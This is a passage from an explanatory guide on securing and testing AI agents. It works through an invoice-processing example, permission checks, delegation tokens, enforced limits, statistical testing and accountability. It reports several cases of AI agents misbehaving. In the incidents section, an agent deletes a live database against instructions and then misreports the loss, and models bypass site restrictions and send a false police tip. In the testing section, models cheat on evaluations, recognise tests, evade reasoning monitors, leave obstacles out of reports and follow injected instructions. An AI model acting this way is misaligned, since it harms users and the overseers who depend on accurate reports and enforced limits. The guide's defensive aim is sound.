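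The agencies' procurement scenario has the same structure. The attacker controls only a minor tool that has no right to approve payments. But the tool's requests go through the procurement agent, so the financial system checks the agent's rights and accepts the requests. Other agents have also come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs, so the damage can spread. If the financial system had been able to identify the user the agent was acting for, and had applied that user's limits as well as the agent's, it could have refused the requests.

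This protection is weaker against prompt injection. If Priya asks the agent to process invoice 4417 and the invoice contains hidden instructions, the requesting user is still Priya. The attacker can't make the agent read a German contract or change bank details. But the agent is allowed to prepare a payment to this supplier, and the attacker may be able to influence the amount.

### Checking permissions at every action

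Some systems check an agent's permissions once, when it starts, and reuse the result. In another Five Eyes scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier and gives it broad access at start-up. When an attacker later takes over the component, the agent still relies on the earlier permission decision, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

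An outdated permission can cause trouble even without an attacker. Suppose the invoice agent starts work for Priya at nine o'clock, and she moves to another department at ten. If the system checks permissions only at start-up, the agent could still open her former suppliers' contracts that afternoon.

The agencies recommend checking identity and permission at every request through one central service. If each check takes a twentieth of a second, processing an invoice in 20 steps takes one second longer, which is little compared with the time the model needs. The larger drawback is that every agent depends on that service.

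Tomašev and colleagues would let agents hold standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, agents would get access to sensitive systems only when they need it and only for the length of the task. A stolen key that expires after ten minutes is far less useful to an attacker than one that lasts a year. But short-lived keys don't help much if an attacker is manipulating the agent itself, since the agent can keep asking for new ones.

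### Sub-agents with fewer rights

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent, which may pass part of that to a third. Tomašev and colleagues propose narrowing access rights at each step. The invoice agent might have access to one invoice, one contract and one order. It could give a sub-agent access to only the invoice and ask it to extract the figures. If the invoice is in Polish, the sub-agent could ask a translation agent for help and share only the second page.

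One way to enforce an agent's limits is with macaroons, a type of access token that researchers described in 2014. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions and a signature. To add a restriction, the holder computes a new signature from the old one and the new restriction, then passes on only the new signature. The recipient can't work backwards to the old signature, so it can add restrictions but can't remove any. Tomašev and colleagues suggest building tokens for agents on this principle. An agent could then, for example, limit a sub-agent to reading a single project folder.

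They also suggest controlling which rights an agent may pass on, because an agent that is good at its own task may be a poor judge of other agents. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that every delegation have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. With that record, the company can cancel the translation agent's access when it stops the invoice agent. Otherwise, sub-agents might keep working after the company shuts down the agent that started them.

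Giving a sub-agent fewer rights limits which systems it can reach, but not what other agents tell it. The invoice agent can't give the translator access to the contract archive, but it can paste a confidential price into the translation request. Delegation also takes time, because a sub-agent that finds it needs the order has to ask the invoice agent for it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that for small, low-risk tasks, the overhead can exceed the value of delegating.

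### What existing standards cover

Many companies already use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The application receives a token that allows only certain actions, such as reading a calendar. IMDA considers it progress that the Model Context Protocol has added OAuth 2.1, but says current authorisation systems typically have fixed permissions and are designed for a single user. They work poorly when an agent serves several people with different rights, creates sub-agents, or needs permissions that change with the risk of the task.

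Tomašev and colleagues looked at newer protocols made for agents and found gaps in each:

| Protocol | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | A common connection to tools, which makes it easier to log every use | A built-in way to narrow access to a tool, for example to reading certain records |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Ways for agents to find each other, hand over tasks and report progress | A standard way to attach proof that an agent did the work properly |
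| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Signed permission to spend up to a set amount | A check on the quality of the work, and a way to recover the money |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | A common process for buying, with proof that someone authorised the payment | Support for tasks that are not purchases |

A deployer can fill some of these gaps itself. If MCP can't narrow a general "contracts" tool, the deployer can instead give the agent a tool whose only function is to return one contract for one supplier number.

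The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a series of posts on agent identity in 2026. The first, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), appeared in August and explains why agents need a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in late October. Design principles are useful to the people who build these systems, but they aren't a standard that a buyer can use to certify a product. For now, the company has to ask vendors specific questions, such as whether a sub-agent gets its own identity and whether the log shows who the sub-agent acted for.

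### Enforced limits and prompt-layer limits

An enforced limit is a restriction imposed by software outside the model, which the agent can't lift by deciding differently. A prompt-layer limit exists only as an instruction to the model. The company could write most of its rules for the invoice agent either way:

| Rule | Prompt-layer limit | Enforced limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave bank details alone | "Never change a supplier's bank details" | The database gives the agent no right to write to that field |
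| Get approval for large payments | "Ask the manager about payments over £10,000" | The payment system holds any such payment until the manager approves it |
| Check the order first | "Always match the order before you prepare a payment" | The payment tool rejects a request without a matched order |
| Don't promise suppliers a payment date | "Do not promise payment dates" | No simple rule can detect every promise, so a clerk reads the drafts |

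Kaptein and colleagues explain that an instruction makes bad sequences of actions less likely but cannot block a forbidden action if the agent proposes it anyway. IMDA prefers enforced limits, especially for risky actions, partly because different users tend to write different instructions, while a limit in the system is the same for everyone.

A third option is to have another model check what the agent is about to do. IMDA considers this most effective where fixed rules are hard to write, as with harmful content. The check can block an action and the agent can't overrule it, but it can fail to recognise a bad action. It belongs alongside fixed rules, which are more reliable for simple items such as bank account numbers.

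Many agents include safety checks in their own code, but an agent that can write and run code may be able to change or avoid them. Kaptein and colleagues count a check as enforcement only if every action has to pass through it. An agent that has to request the check may skip it.

### Three incidents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan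 but not change anything. Both measures limit what the agent can do, so they don't depend on it obeying an instruction.

The second incident, in August 2026, happened in another company's system. An Australian asked an AI assistant to get a place in a gym class. According to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the booking system checked who could make a booking or join a queue, but not who could remove someone else from a queue. The software company told Australia's ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, so it isn't publicly clear whether it has fixed the gap.

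GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Directorate responded by repeating its low-risk rule, this time for individuals, and telling them to review what their agents do, particularly where other people or outside services are involved. The Directorate also told organisations with online services to scan their software for weaknesses and properly authenticate users. The user could hardly have known that the gym's system lacked a check. Limiting the agent to its task might have helped, because booking a class doesn't require removing anyone from a list.

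The third example is a set of incidents that Anthropic reported in October 2026, in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the models exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have submitted, and bypassed restrictions on certain public data. One model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic considered the incidents less severe than earlier ones, briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved.

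The missing limit here was a barrier between the tests and the live web. Submitting a test form does no harm on a copy of a website, but on the real site somebody receives it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. It had already added a check after other incidents in the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes software that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But it could miss a model submitting a form on a site it is allowed to visit, because that isn't an escape.

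These cases became known because a user complained or a company investigated itself, so they don't show how often agents do such things. Still, if the invoice agent ever has to use suppliers' websites, the company can't assume that those sites will reject an improper request. It could limit the agent to named sites and give it accounts that can download invoices but not change anything.

### Violations that exist only in a sequence

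The invoice agent is allowed to open contracts to check prices, and to email suppliers once a clerk has approved the draft. A permission system that checks each action separately would let it open supplier A's contract and then email supplier B within one task, which could reveal A's prices to B.

This is the central problem in Kaptein and colleagues' paper. They call the steps an agent has taken so far its path, and define a policy as a function that scores the next step in the light of that path:

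π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent and its entry in the register, P is the path so far, s is the action the agent proposes, and Σ (sigma) is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce each decision.

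Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't, regardless of what happened before. An instruction in a prompt doesn't fit the definition because it doesn't evaluate actions.

The shared record is necessary to detect violations that involve two agents. A bank may have to keep its advisers, who know about secret deals, apart from its traders. If an adviser's agent has read about a deal and then asks a trader's agent for help, each may be acting within its own permissions, so a record of only one agent would not reveal the problem.

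#### From scores to decisions

When several policies apply, the paper combines their scores into the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Two policies with scores of 0.2 and 0.5 give a total of 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. Depending on the total, the software allows the action, pauses it (perhaps to ask a person), or blocks it and ends the task. The organisation sets a limit on expected violations and tries to get as much useful work done as it can within that limit. The calculation has to include usefulness because software that blocked everything would have no violations.

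The formula treats the policies as independent, which they often won't be. If two policies both respond to a confidential contract, the formula counts the same concern twice. Small scores can also accumulate. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of about 0.4, which might block an action that no single policy rates as serious. Kaptein and colleagues recognise this second problem and suggest running new policies for a while before letting them block anything.

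#### Policies for the invoice agent

One of the paper's example policies gives each piece of data a sensitivity level. When the agent tries to send something outside, the policy scores that action by dividing the highest level the agent has read so far by the maximum level. If contracts are level 3 out of 4, every outside email after the agent opens a contract scores at least 0.75. The invoice agent opens a contract for almost every invoice, so this policy would hold up nearly all its emails, including harmless ones.

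A narrower policy would work better. The software could keep a list of the suppliers whose records the agent has opened during the task, and block an email to one supplier if another is on the list. It would need to store only this short list, not the whole path. According to the paper, most policies likewise need just a few facts, such as the number of steps so far or whether a person has given approval.

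Another of the paper's examples blocks external actions by high-risk agents unless the path contains a human approval. Read literally, this rule means that Priya's approval of one email would also permit every later email in the same task. Each approval should apply only to one exact message and recipient.

Some sequences of actions span more than one task. If payments over £10,000 need a manager's approval, a dishonest supplier could split an £18,000 bill into two invoices of £9,000 and send them a week apart. The agent would process each invoice as a separate task, and neither task would break a rule. To catch this, the payment system would have to keep a running total for each supplier.

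#### How far to trust the approach

The two-step example is enough to show that some rules depend on earlier steps. It is less certain that the full system works. The paper reports no experiments, and its scores are not yet real probabilities because nobody has enough records of agents' work with the violations marked. All three researchers work at Kyvvu, which develops this kind of software. Kyvvu's product currently uses the scores as measures of seriousness.

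The approach also assumes that agents don't plan around the rules. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues called this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile, and the later incidents make it look more fragile. An agent that tries another route after a refusal may end up on a path that no policy covers, even if it hasn't studied the rules. Agents that can run code are a particular problem because they may bypass the check entirely. The invoice agent doesn't need to run code, so the company can leave that ability out.

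### Limiting the damage

Permissions and policies will sometimes let a bad action through, and the company can decide beforehand how much harm such an action could do.

The company could isolate the invoice agent so that it reaches the mailbox, the purchasing database, the contract archive and the payment system, but not the open web. The agent then couldn't look up a new supplier in the public company register, so the company would have to open a connection to that one site or leave the check to a clerk. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend preventing agents from writing to their own logs, so that a compromised agent can't hide what it did.

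Spending limits cap losses. At about 95 invoices a working day, averaging £1,500 each, the agent would prepare payments worth around £142,500 a day. A daily limit of £200,000 would leave room for normal variation, but 200 invoices arriving on the last day of the month would come to £300,000, and a third of that would have to wait. A small fraud, such as a false £900 invoice from a supplier already on file, could still pass every automatic limit described so far.

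Rate limits restrict how often the agent can act. An agent stuck in a loop could query the purchasing database once a second, or 86,400 times a day. If a typical invoice takes 20 steps, the company might stop the agent after 60 and pass the invoice to a clerk. But the most complicated invoices take the most steps, so the limit will affect the cases where a capable agent would save the most work.

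An agent's actions are easiest to undo inside the company's own systems. The supplier database can keep old versions of each record, though this takes more storage. The mail system can hold outgoing messages for half an hour, though suppliers then wait longer for answers. Restoring a record doesn't reverse what happened while it was wrong. If the agent used an incorrect discount for three days, someone has to find every payment from those days. Actions on other organisations' systems may be impossible to undo, as the gym's other customer discovered.

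A shutdown should take away the agent's access. Cancelling the agent's key works even if it ignores an instruction to stop, which is only a prompt-layer limit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest automatically cancelling the agent's key and those of its sub-agents when monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour. If the invoice agent has its own identity, the company can stop it without locking out the finance department.

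Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause errors. If the agent has prepared a payment but not yet marked the invoice as processed, it may prepare the same payment again after a restart. The payment system should therefore refuse a second payment for the same supplier and invoice number. People also have to take over the agent's work. At ten minutes an invoice, a day's 95 invoices would take almost 16 hours, or two full-time clerks. The company needs to know who would do this work before it relies on the shutdown in its incident response.

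Refusal by default means the system blocks anything it has no rule to allow, and also blocks the agent when the checking service is down. Kaptein and colleagues consider this the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. If the service fails 0.5% of the time, the invoice agent will be blocked for about 50 minutes of a working month. That hardly matters for invoices, but it could be dangerous for an agent that passes on hospital alarms. The list of allowed actions also needs maintenance. If it is too short, the system keeps blocking harmless actions and employees look for ways to bypass it. If nobody removes old entries, the agent keeps rights it no longer needs.

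The Five Eyes agencies also recommend that agents keep some functions when others fail. During an outage, the invoice agent might continue reading new invoices but prepare no payments. It would be reading without the central check, so the company has to decide in advance which data it is willing to expose this way.

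## Testing an agent before release

The company can test an enforced limit much like ordinary software. A tester uses the invoice agent's key to request a change to a supplier's bank details and checks that the database rejects it. The model plays no part in the rejection, so the result should stay the same until somebody changes the settings. The agent's decisions need a different kind of test, because the agent may handle an invoice correctly once and get the same one wrong the next time.

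### More than the final answer

Suppose a supplier has two contracts, one of them expired, and both give the same price for printer paper. The agent opens the expired contract and prepares a payment for the right amount. A test that checks only the amount would pass the agent, even though the agent would get the amount wrong if the two prices differed.

IMDA therefore recommends testing the entire workflow, including the agent's reasoning and its use of tools. For the invoice agent, the tests might include these:

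| What to test | Test case | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The whole task | Only 20 of the 40 chairs on the invoice arrived | The prepared payment covers 20 chairs |
| Procedure | The invoice has no order number | The agent finds and matches the order before it prepares a payment |
| Choice and use of tools | The supplier has a current contract and an expired one | The agent opens the current one, using the right supplier number |
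| Requests for approval | One invoice is for £12,000 and another for £300 | Only the larger one goes to the manager |
| Tool failure | The contract system doesn't respond | The agent prepares no payment and passes the invoice to a clerk |
| Hostile input | Hidden text asks for another supplier's prices | The prices appear in no email, note or payment reference |

The approval test includes a small invoice because an agent that sent everything to the manager would pass a test with only large invoices. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, recommend testing both the cases where an agent should do something and the cases where it shouldn't. They also warn against grading the exact sequence of tool calls, which penalises agents that reach a correct result by another route. IMDA wants tests to cover the sequence of calls. The company can follow both recommendations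 by checking the sequence only where its procedure requires one. For example, the agent must match the invoice to the purchase order before it prepares a payment, but it can read the contract and the delivery note in either order.

The tester should check the results in the company's systems instead of relying on the agent's description of its work. El Filali and Bedar give the example of reading a simulated mail server's log to find out whether the agent sent an email. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, proposes security measures that a team can calculate from such records, including an "unsafe action rate" and a "policy adherence rate". These are worth reporting separately from the share of tasks completed, because an agent can process every invoice and still break a rule on some of them.

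Each run needs a fresh copy of the test systems. If the tester runs the same invoice twice in one database, the agent may find the payment from the first run and reject the invoice as a duplicate. That would look like an error even though the agent did the right thing. Leftover files can also make an agent look better than it is, because it can reuse work from an earlier run.

Simple software can check a payment, but not whether an email to a supplier is clear and polite. A second model can grade the emails, though El Filali and Bedar caution that such graders tend to give higher scores to longer texts and to texts from their own model family. They suggest letting the grader answer "unknown" and comparing its verdicts with human experts' verdicts. The tests may also be wrong, so if the agent fails one test on every attempt, the company should check whether anyone could pass it.

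### From a risk to a decision

El Filali and Bedar distinguish risk assessment, which identifies what could go wrong, from evaluation, which measures whether and how often it does. They connect the two in a chain that ends in a decision. The payment system already refuses a second payment for the same invoice number, but a supplier may send an unpaid bill again under a new number. For that risk, the chain might look like this:

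| Step | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Risk | The company pays the same bill twice |
| Requirement | The agent never prepares a payment for goods that the company has already paid for |
| Repeated test | The agent processes 300 different resent bills, with the model, instructions and tools unchanged throughout |
| Threshold | No duplicate payments |
| Decision | If the agent meets the threshold, it may handle resent bills. Otherwise a clerk handles them until the company has corrected the agent and tested it again |

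The company should set the threshold before it sees the results. Otherwise, a project team that finds three duplicates in 300 after six weeks of work may decide that 99% is good enough. The company should also keep the test cases, grading rules and results so that an auditor can later see why it approved the agent.

A failed test must have consequences. OpenAI used what it calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before it allowed internal use of its GPT-6 Astra model, so a failure could prevent the company's own staff from using the model.

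El Filali and Bedar drew on guides from companies and practitioners and did no experiment comparing teams that follow this chain with teams that don't. The chain is useful mainly because someone has to say in advance which result would stop the project.

### How Google, CDL and GovTech tested agents

Google and three Singapore government bodies tested computer use agents on three public sector tasks: checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping citizens apply for social assistance. IMDA, which took part, describes several failures that checking only the final result might have missed or left unexplained.

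In the social assistance test, the agent had to leave out personal details that the application didn't need, but in a significant number of cases it included them. The testers' record of its reasoning at each step showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to pass on everything it knew. The partners suggest that this finding could lead to more specific instructions. Those would still limit the agent only through its prompt, so a safer design might remove the details before the agent sees them.

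Because the agent in the chatbot task had to talk to chatbots that other people run, the testers tried a malicious chatbot that put instructions in its replies. The agent sometimes followed these instructions and opened arbitrary web addresses. A list of permitted sites would block most such visits. The agent also worked from screenshots and had trouble copying long replies accurately, which short test prompts might never have revealed. The account gives no failure rates, so it is more useful as a source of test ideas than as a measure of how safe the agents were.

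City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company, worried mostly about leaks from an internal agent that answers employees' questions. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested it with seven user accounts across four areas of data. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and approached forbidden topics gradually, so that an employee with access only to property data might end up asking about a hotel's quarterly revenue. They then compared the answers with those an authorised user received, which helps to detect partial leaks. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them. The invoice company could test its own agent in a similar way, by writing to it as one supplier and asking indirectly about another's prices.

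GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested coding agents before giving them to its developers in October 2025. The tests covered manipulation of the agents, invented information and compromised Model Context Protocol servers. GovTech then started with its own employees and lower-risk systems, without connecting the agents to any such servers. Meanwhile, it built central logging and had a red team, a group that plays the attacker, test the safeguards for the next phase. Early use revealed more ordinary problems, including faulty network settings and too many approval requests. To reduce the requests, GovTech let users run agents in a sandbox, where some commands need no approval. Tests of attacks and failures would probably not have revealed that approvers were tired of the requests, which is one reason to release agents in stages.

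### Why one success says little

An agent that completes a task correctly 70% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and a 34.3% chance (0.7³) of succeeding on all three. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k suits work where a person can pick the best of several drafts. An agent that makes payments gets one attempt at each invoice and has to succeed on all of them, so pass^k is the better measure.

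A small number of runs can make an agent look more consistent than it is. If an agent passes a test five times out of six, the simple estimate of its chance of passing four times in a row is (5/6)⁴, or 48%. A stricter estimate is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six runs leave out the failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses this stricter calculation in a benchmark that Google researchers published in November.

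The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

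Small differences between models grow in the same way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when each had to be right all 16 times. A company that compared their single-try scores might consider them nearly equal.

If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. A deployer therefore needs to run each test several times to find occasional errors, and to test many different cases to find the ones the agent consistently gets wrong. For example, a supplier's unusual invoice layout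 could cause the same error every month.

The 85.8% is not an estimate of reliability in everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and tested single answers without tools. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody measured how consistent they were across repeated tries and variants. About 73% of the model's wrong answers were errors in visual perception, and many were only slightly wrong. This matters for anyone who processes scanned documents, because one wrong digit on an invoice can be expensive. The company's tests should therefore include crooked scans and faint print.

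### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the company tests the agent on 300 invoices and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, and the runs were independent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under 1%, an agent that processes 2,000 invoices a month would still make errors on almost 20 of them.

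An agent that mishandles one invoice in 200 would complete the same test without an error about 22% of the time. A clean result is encouraging, but the test is too small to distinguish a good agent from an excellent one.

As a rule of thumb, the number of clean runs needed is 3 divided by the error rate that the company wants to rule out:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Most bad invoices a month at that rate |
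|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 0.2 |

The company would need 15 months to receive 30,000 invoices. It might generate some of them instead, but the bound would then apply partly to generated invoices, which may lack the oddities of real ones. If the company can accept an error only once in 10,000 invoices, an enforced limit is more practical than a longer test.

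The calculation also assumes that the 300 runs are independent and resemble the agent's future work, and a test can easily break these assumptions. If the company runs 30 invoices ten times each, it may have tested only 30 different situations. In the worst case, where the agent either always or never fails on a given invoice, the test rules out only error rates above about 10%.

A random sample may also include too few difficult invoices. If 300 of the company's 2,000 monthly invoices need judgement, a random sample of 300 would include about 45 of them. If the agent made no errors on those 45, the company could rule out only an error rate above about 6% on the invoices that most need an agent. The company would learn more by testing 300 difficult invoices separately from the routine ones.

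One error in 300 runs raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%, which doesn't have to end the project. If the company corrects the agent's instructions and repeats the same 300 invoices until all of them pass, it has fitted the agent to those invoices, and a clean result is much weaker evidence of how it will handle others. The company needs to test the corrected agent on new invoices that nobody used while making the correction.

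### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Testing an agent on ordinary invoices, however many, can't establish an upper limit on the risk from attacks. Suppose only one wording in a million can make the agent reveal a confidential price. A test with 30,000 ordinary invoices would almost certainly miss that wording, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The company therefore has to test the agent with people who are trying to make it fail.

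*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on agents that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The agents worked in simulated offices, banks and travel services, and the testers hid malicious instructions in the emails and files that the agents read. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tried them on other office tasks. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a company to hijack its agent.

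Repeated attempts also helped the attackers, raising the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would succeed almost every time, so the agents must have resisted some of the tasks fairly consistently. Averages can hide these differences, and CAISI recommends reporting each malicious task separately, since a harmless email to a stranger and the theft of a database shouldn't count equally.

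That model is now old, and newer ones are harder to hijack with known attacks, but attackers still succeed when enough of them try. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on each. The number of successes varied sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often also worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was less common.

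These results help a company choose a model, but no model in the contest was safe enough to rely on alone. The invoice company should also test what happens after an attack succeeds. Testers can replace the model with a simple script that uses the agent's key to attempt everything an attacker might want, such as reading another supplier's contract, changing bank details or releasing a payment. If the other systems block an action, a hijacked agent can't take it either, however well the hidden text is written. The company can then decide whether the actions that succeeded, such as a false payment to an existing supplier, are acceptable.

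### Agents that cheat or recognise the test

An agent can pass a test without doing the work. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved some security exercises by looking up the answers online. Only the record of the agent's steps revealed this, because the answers were correct.

Cheating can make a score hard to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer, and in another it exploited its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the final measurement depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts. In the invoice test, the company should keep the correct amounts where the agent can't read them.

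A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores from a more test-aware model are a bad sign, because the model can more easily recognise the tests. This is an inference, since we can't tell from the scores alone whether the model would have behaved differently outside the tests.

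Two studies of Anthropic's models come closer to measuring the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single test environment.

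Anthropic examined the internal activity of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this figure doesn't show how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

OpenAI studies whether models recognise tests as part of "metagaming", its term for a model's reasoning about the oversight outside the scenario it is in. Recognising a test isn't harmful in itself, but OpenAI considers metagaming worth studying because a model needs such reasoning before it can deliberately get around monitoring.

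More realistic tests can reduce the problem. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 recognised ordinary evaluations 99.72% of the time, but much less often when OpenAI recreated real usage. The invoice company can similarly replay last year's invoices, with their original dates and attachments, in copies of its systems. Obviously invented details, such as "Test Supplier Ltd" or an amount of £1,000.00, could reveal the test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend varying the timing of evaluations and the presence of other agents. The incidents that Anthropic reported in October 2026 show why the copies must have no connection to real suppliers.

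The company could also repeat peralice's comparison by telling the agent in half of the runs that it is being tested. A large difference in behaviour between the two halves would be a clear warning, but the absence of one would be harder to interpret, because the agent might behave the same way everywhere or might have recognised the test in both halves.

Despite these weaknesses, tests can reveal problems serious enough to stop a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

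GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of these tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An invoice agent that did this might prepare a payment from the order alone when the contract system is down, then report that it had checked the invoice. The company can test for this by removing a contract and seeing whether the agent reports it missing.

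### A vendor's results and the deployer's own set-up

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. This is good evidence of improvement on that test, but a 0% result should be reported with the number of runs. If there were 50, for example, the true rate could still be almost 6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

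The same model can behave differently in another configuration. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. When SecureBio asked for help with evading biological screening, an early version without the outer filters rarely refused, while the versions with full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without those filters. A buyer therefore needs to know which configuration the vendor tested and whether it is the one on sale.

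Comparisons between models are useful, especially when outside testers run the same tasks on each. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its task in 0.8% of scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. Such a large gap is a good reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra for work with payments, but it could still cheat on more than 0.8% of invoices.

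No vendor has tested the company's mailbox, contracts, instructions and permissions together. A model that never exceeded its scope in the vendor's tests could still open an expired contract because the company's search tool lists old contracts first. The company can use the vendor's results to decide which models to try, but it has to run its own tests on the complete agent. If the vendor later replaces the model, the 300 clean runs will have been done on a different agent from the one the company is using.

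## Who is responsible for what an agent does

Suppose a vendor replaces the model behind the invoice agent, and a week later a clerk releases a payment that overpays a supplier by £2,700. A manager had decided that one clerk could check 95 payments a day. IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. An outsider therefore knows whom to approach, but the company still has to work out who fixes the fault and who bears the loss.

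### From model developer to user

IMDA describes a chain of parties behind an agent. In a typical arrangement, each can see and change only part of it:

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own training and test results, and perhaps customers' text if the contract allows | The model |
| Platform provider, which hosts models and sells the means to build agents | Usage, errors and traffic | Default settings and the model versions on offer |
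| Tool provider | The requests its tool receives, but seldom the reason for them | What the tool does and how its description reads |
| System provider, which assembles the agent | The agent's design, instructions and test results | Instructions, workflow and built-in limits |
| Deployer | Its own data, permissions and payments | Permissions, approvals and whether the agent runs at all |
| User | The request and whatever the screen shows | The request and the answer to an approval |

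The model developer can't know that a supplier's contract has expired, and the deployer can't inspect how the model was trained. One organisation can also have several roles. If the company builds the invoice agent itself, it is both system provider and deployer, so it has more control over the agent and shares responsibility with fewer parties.

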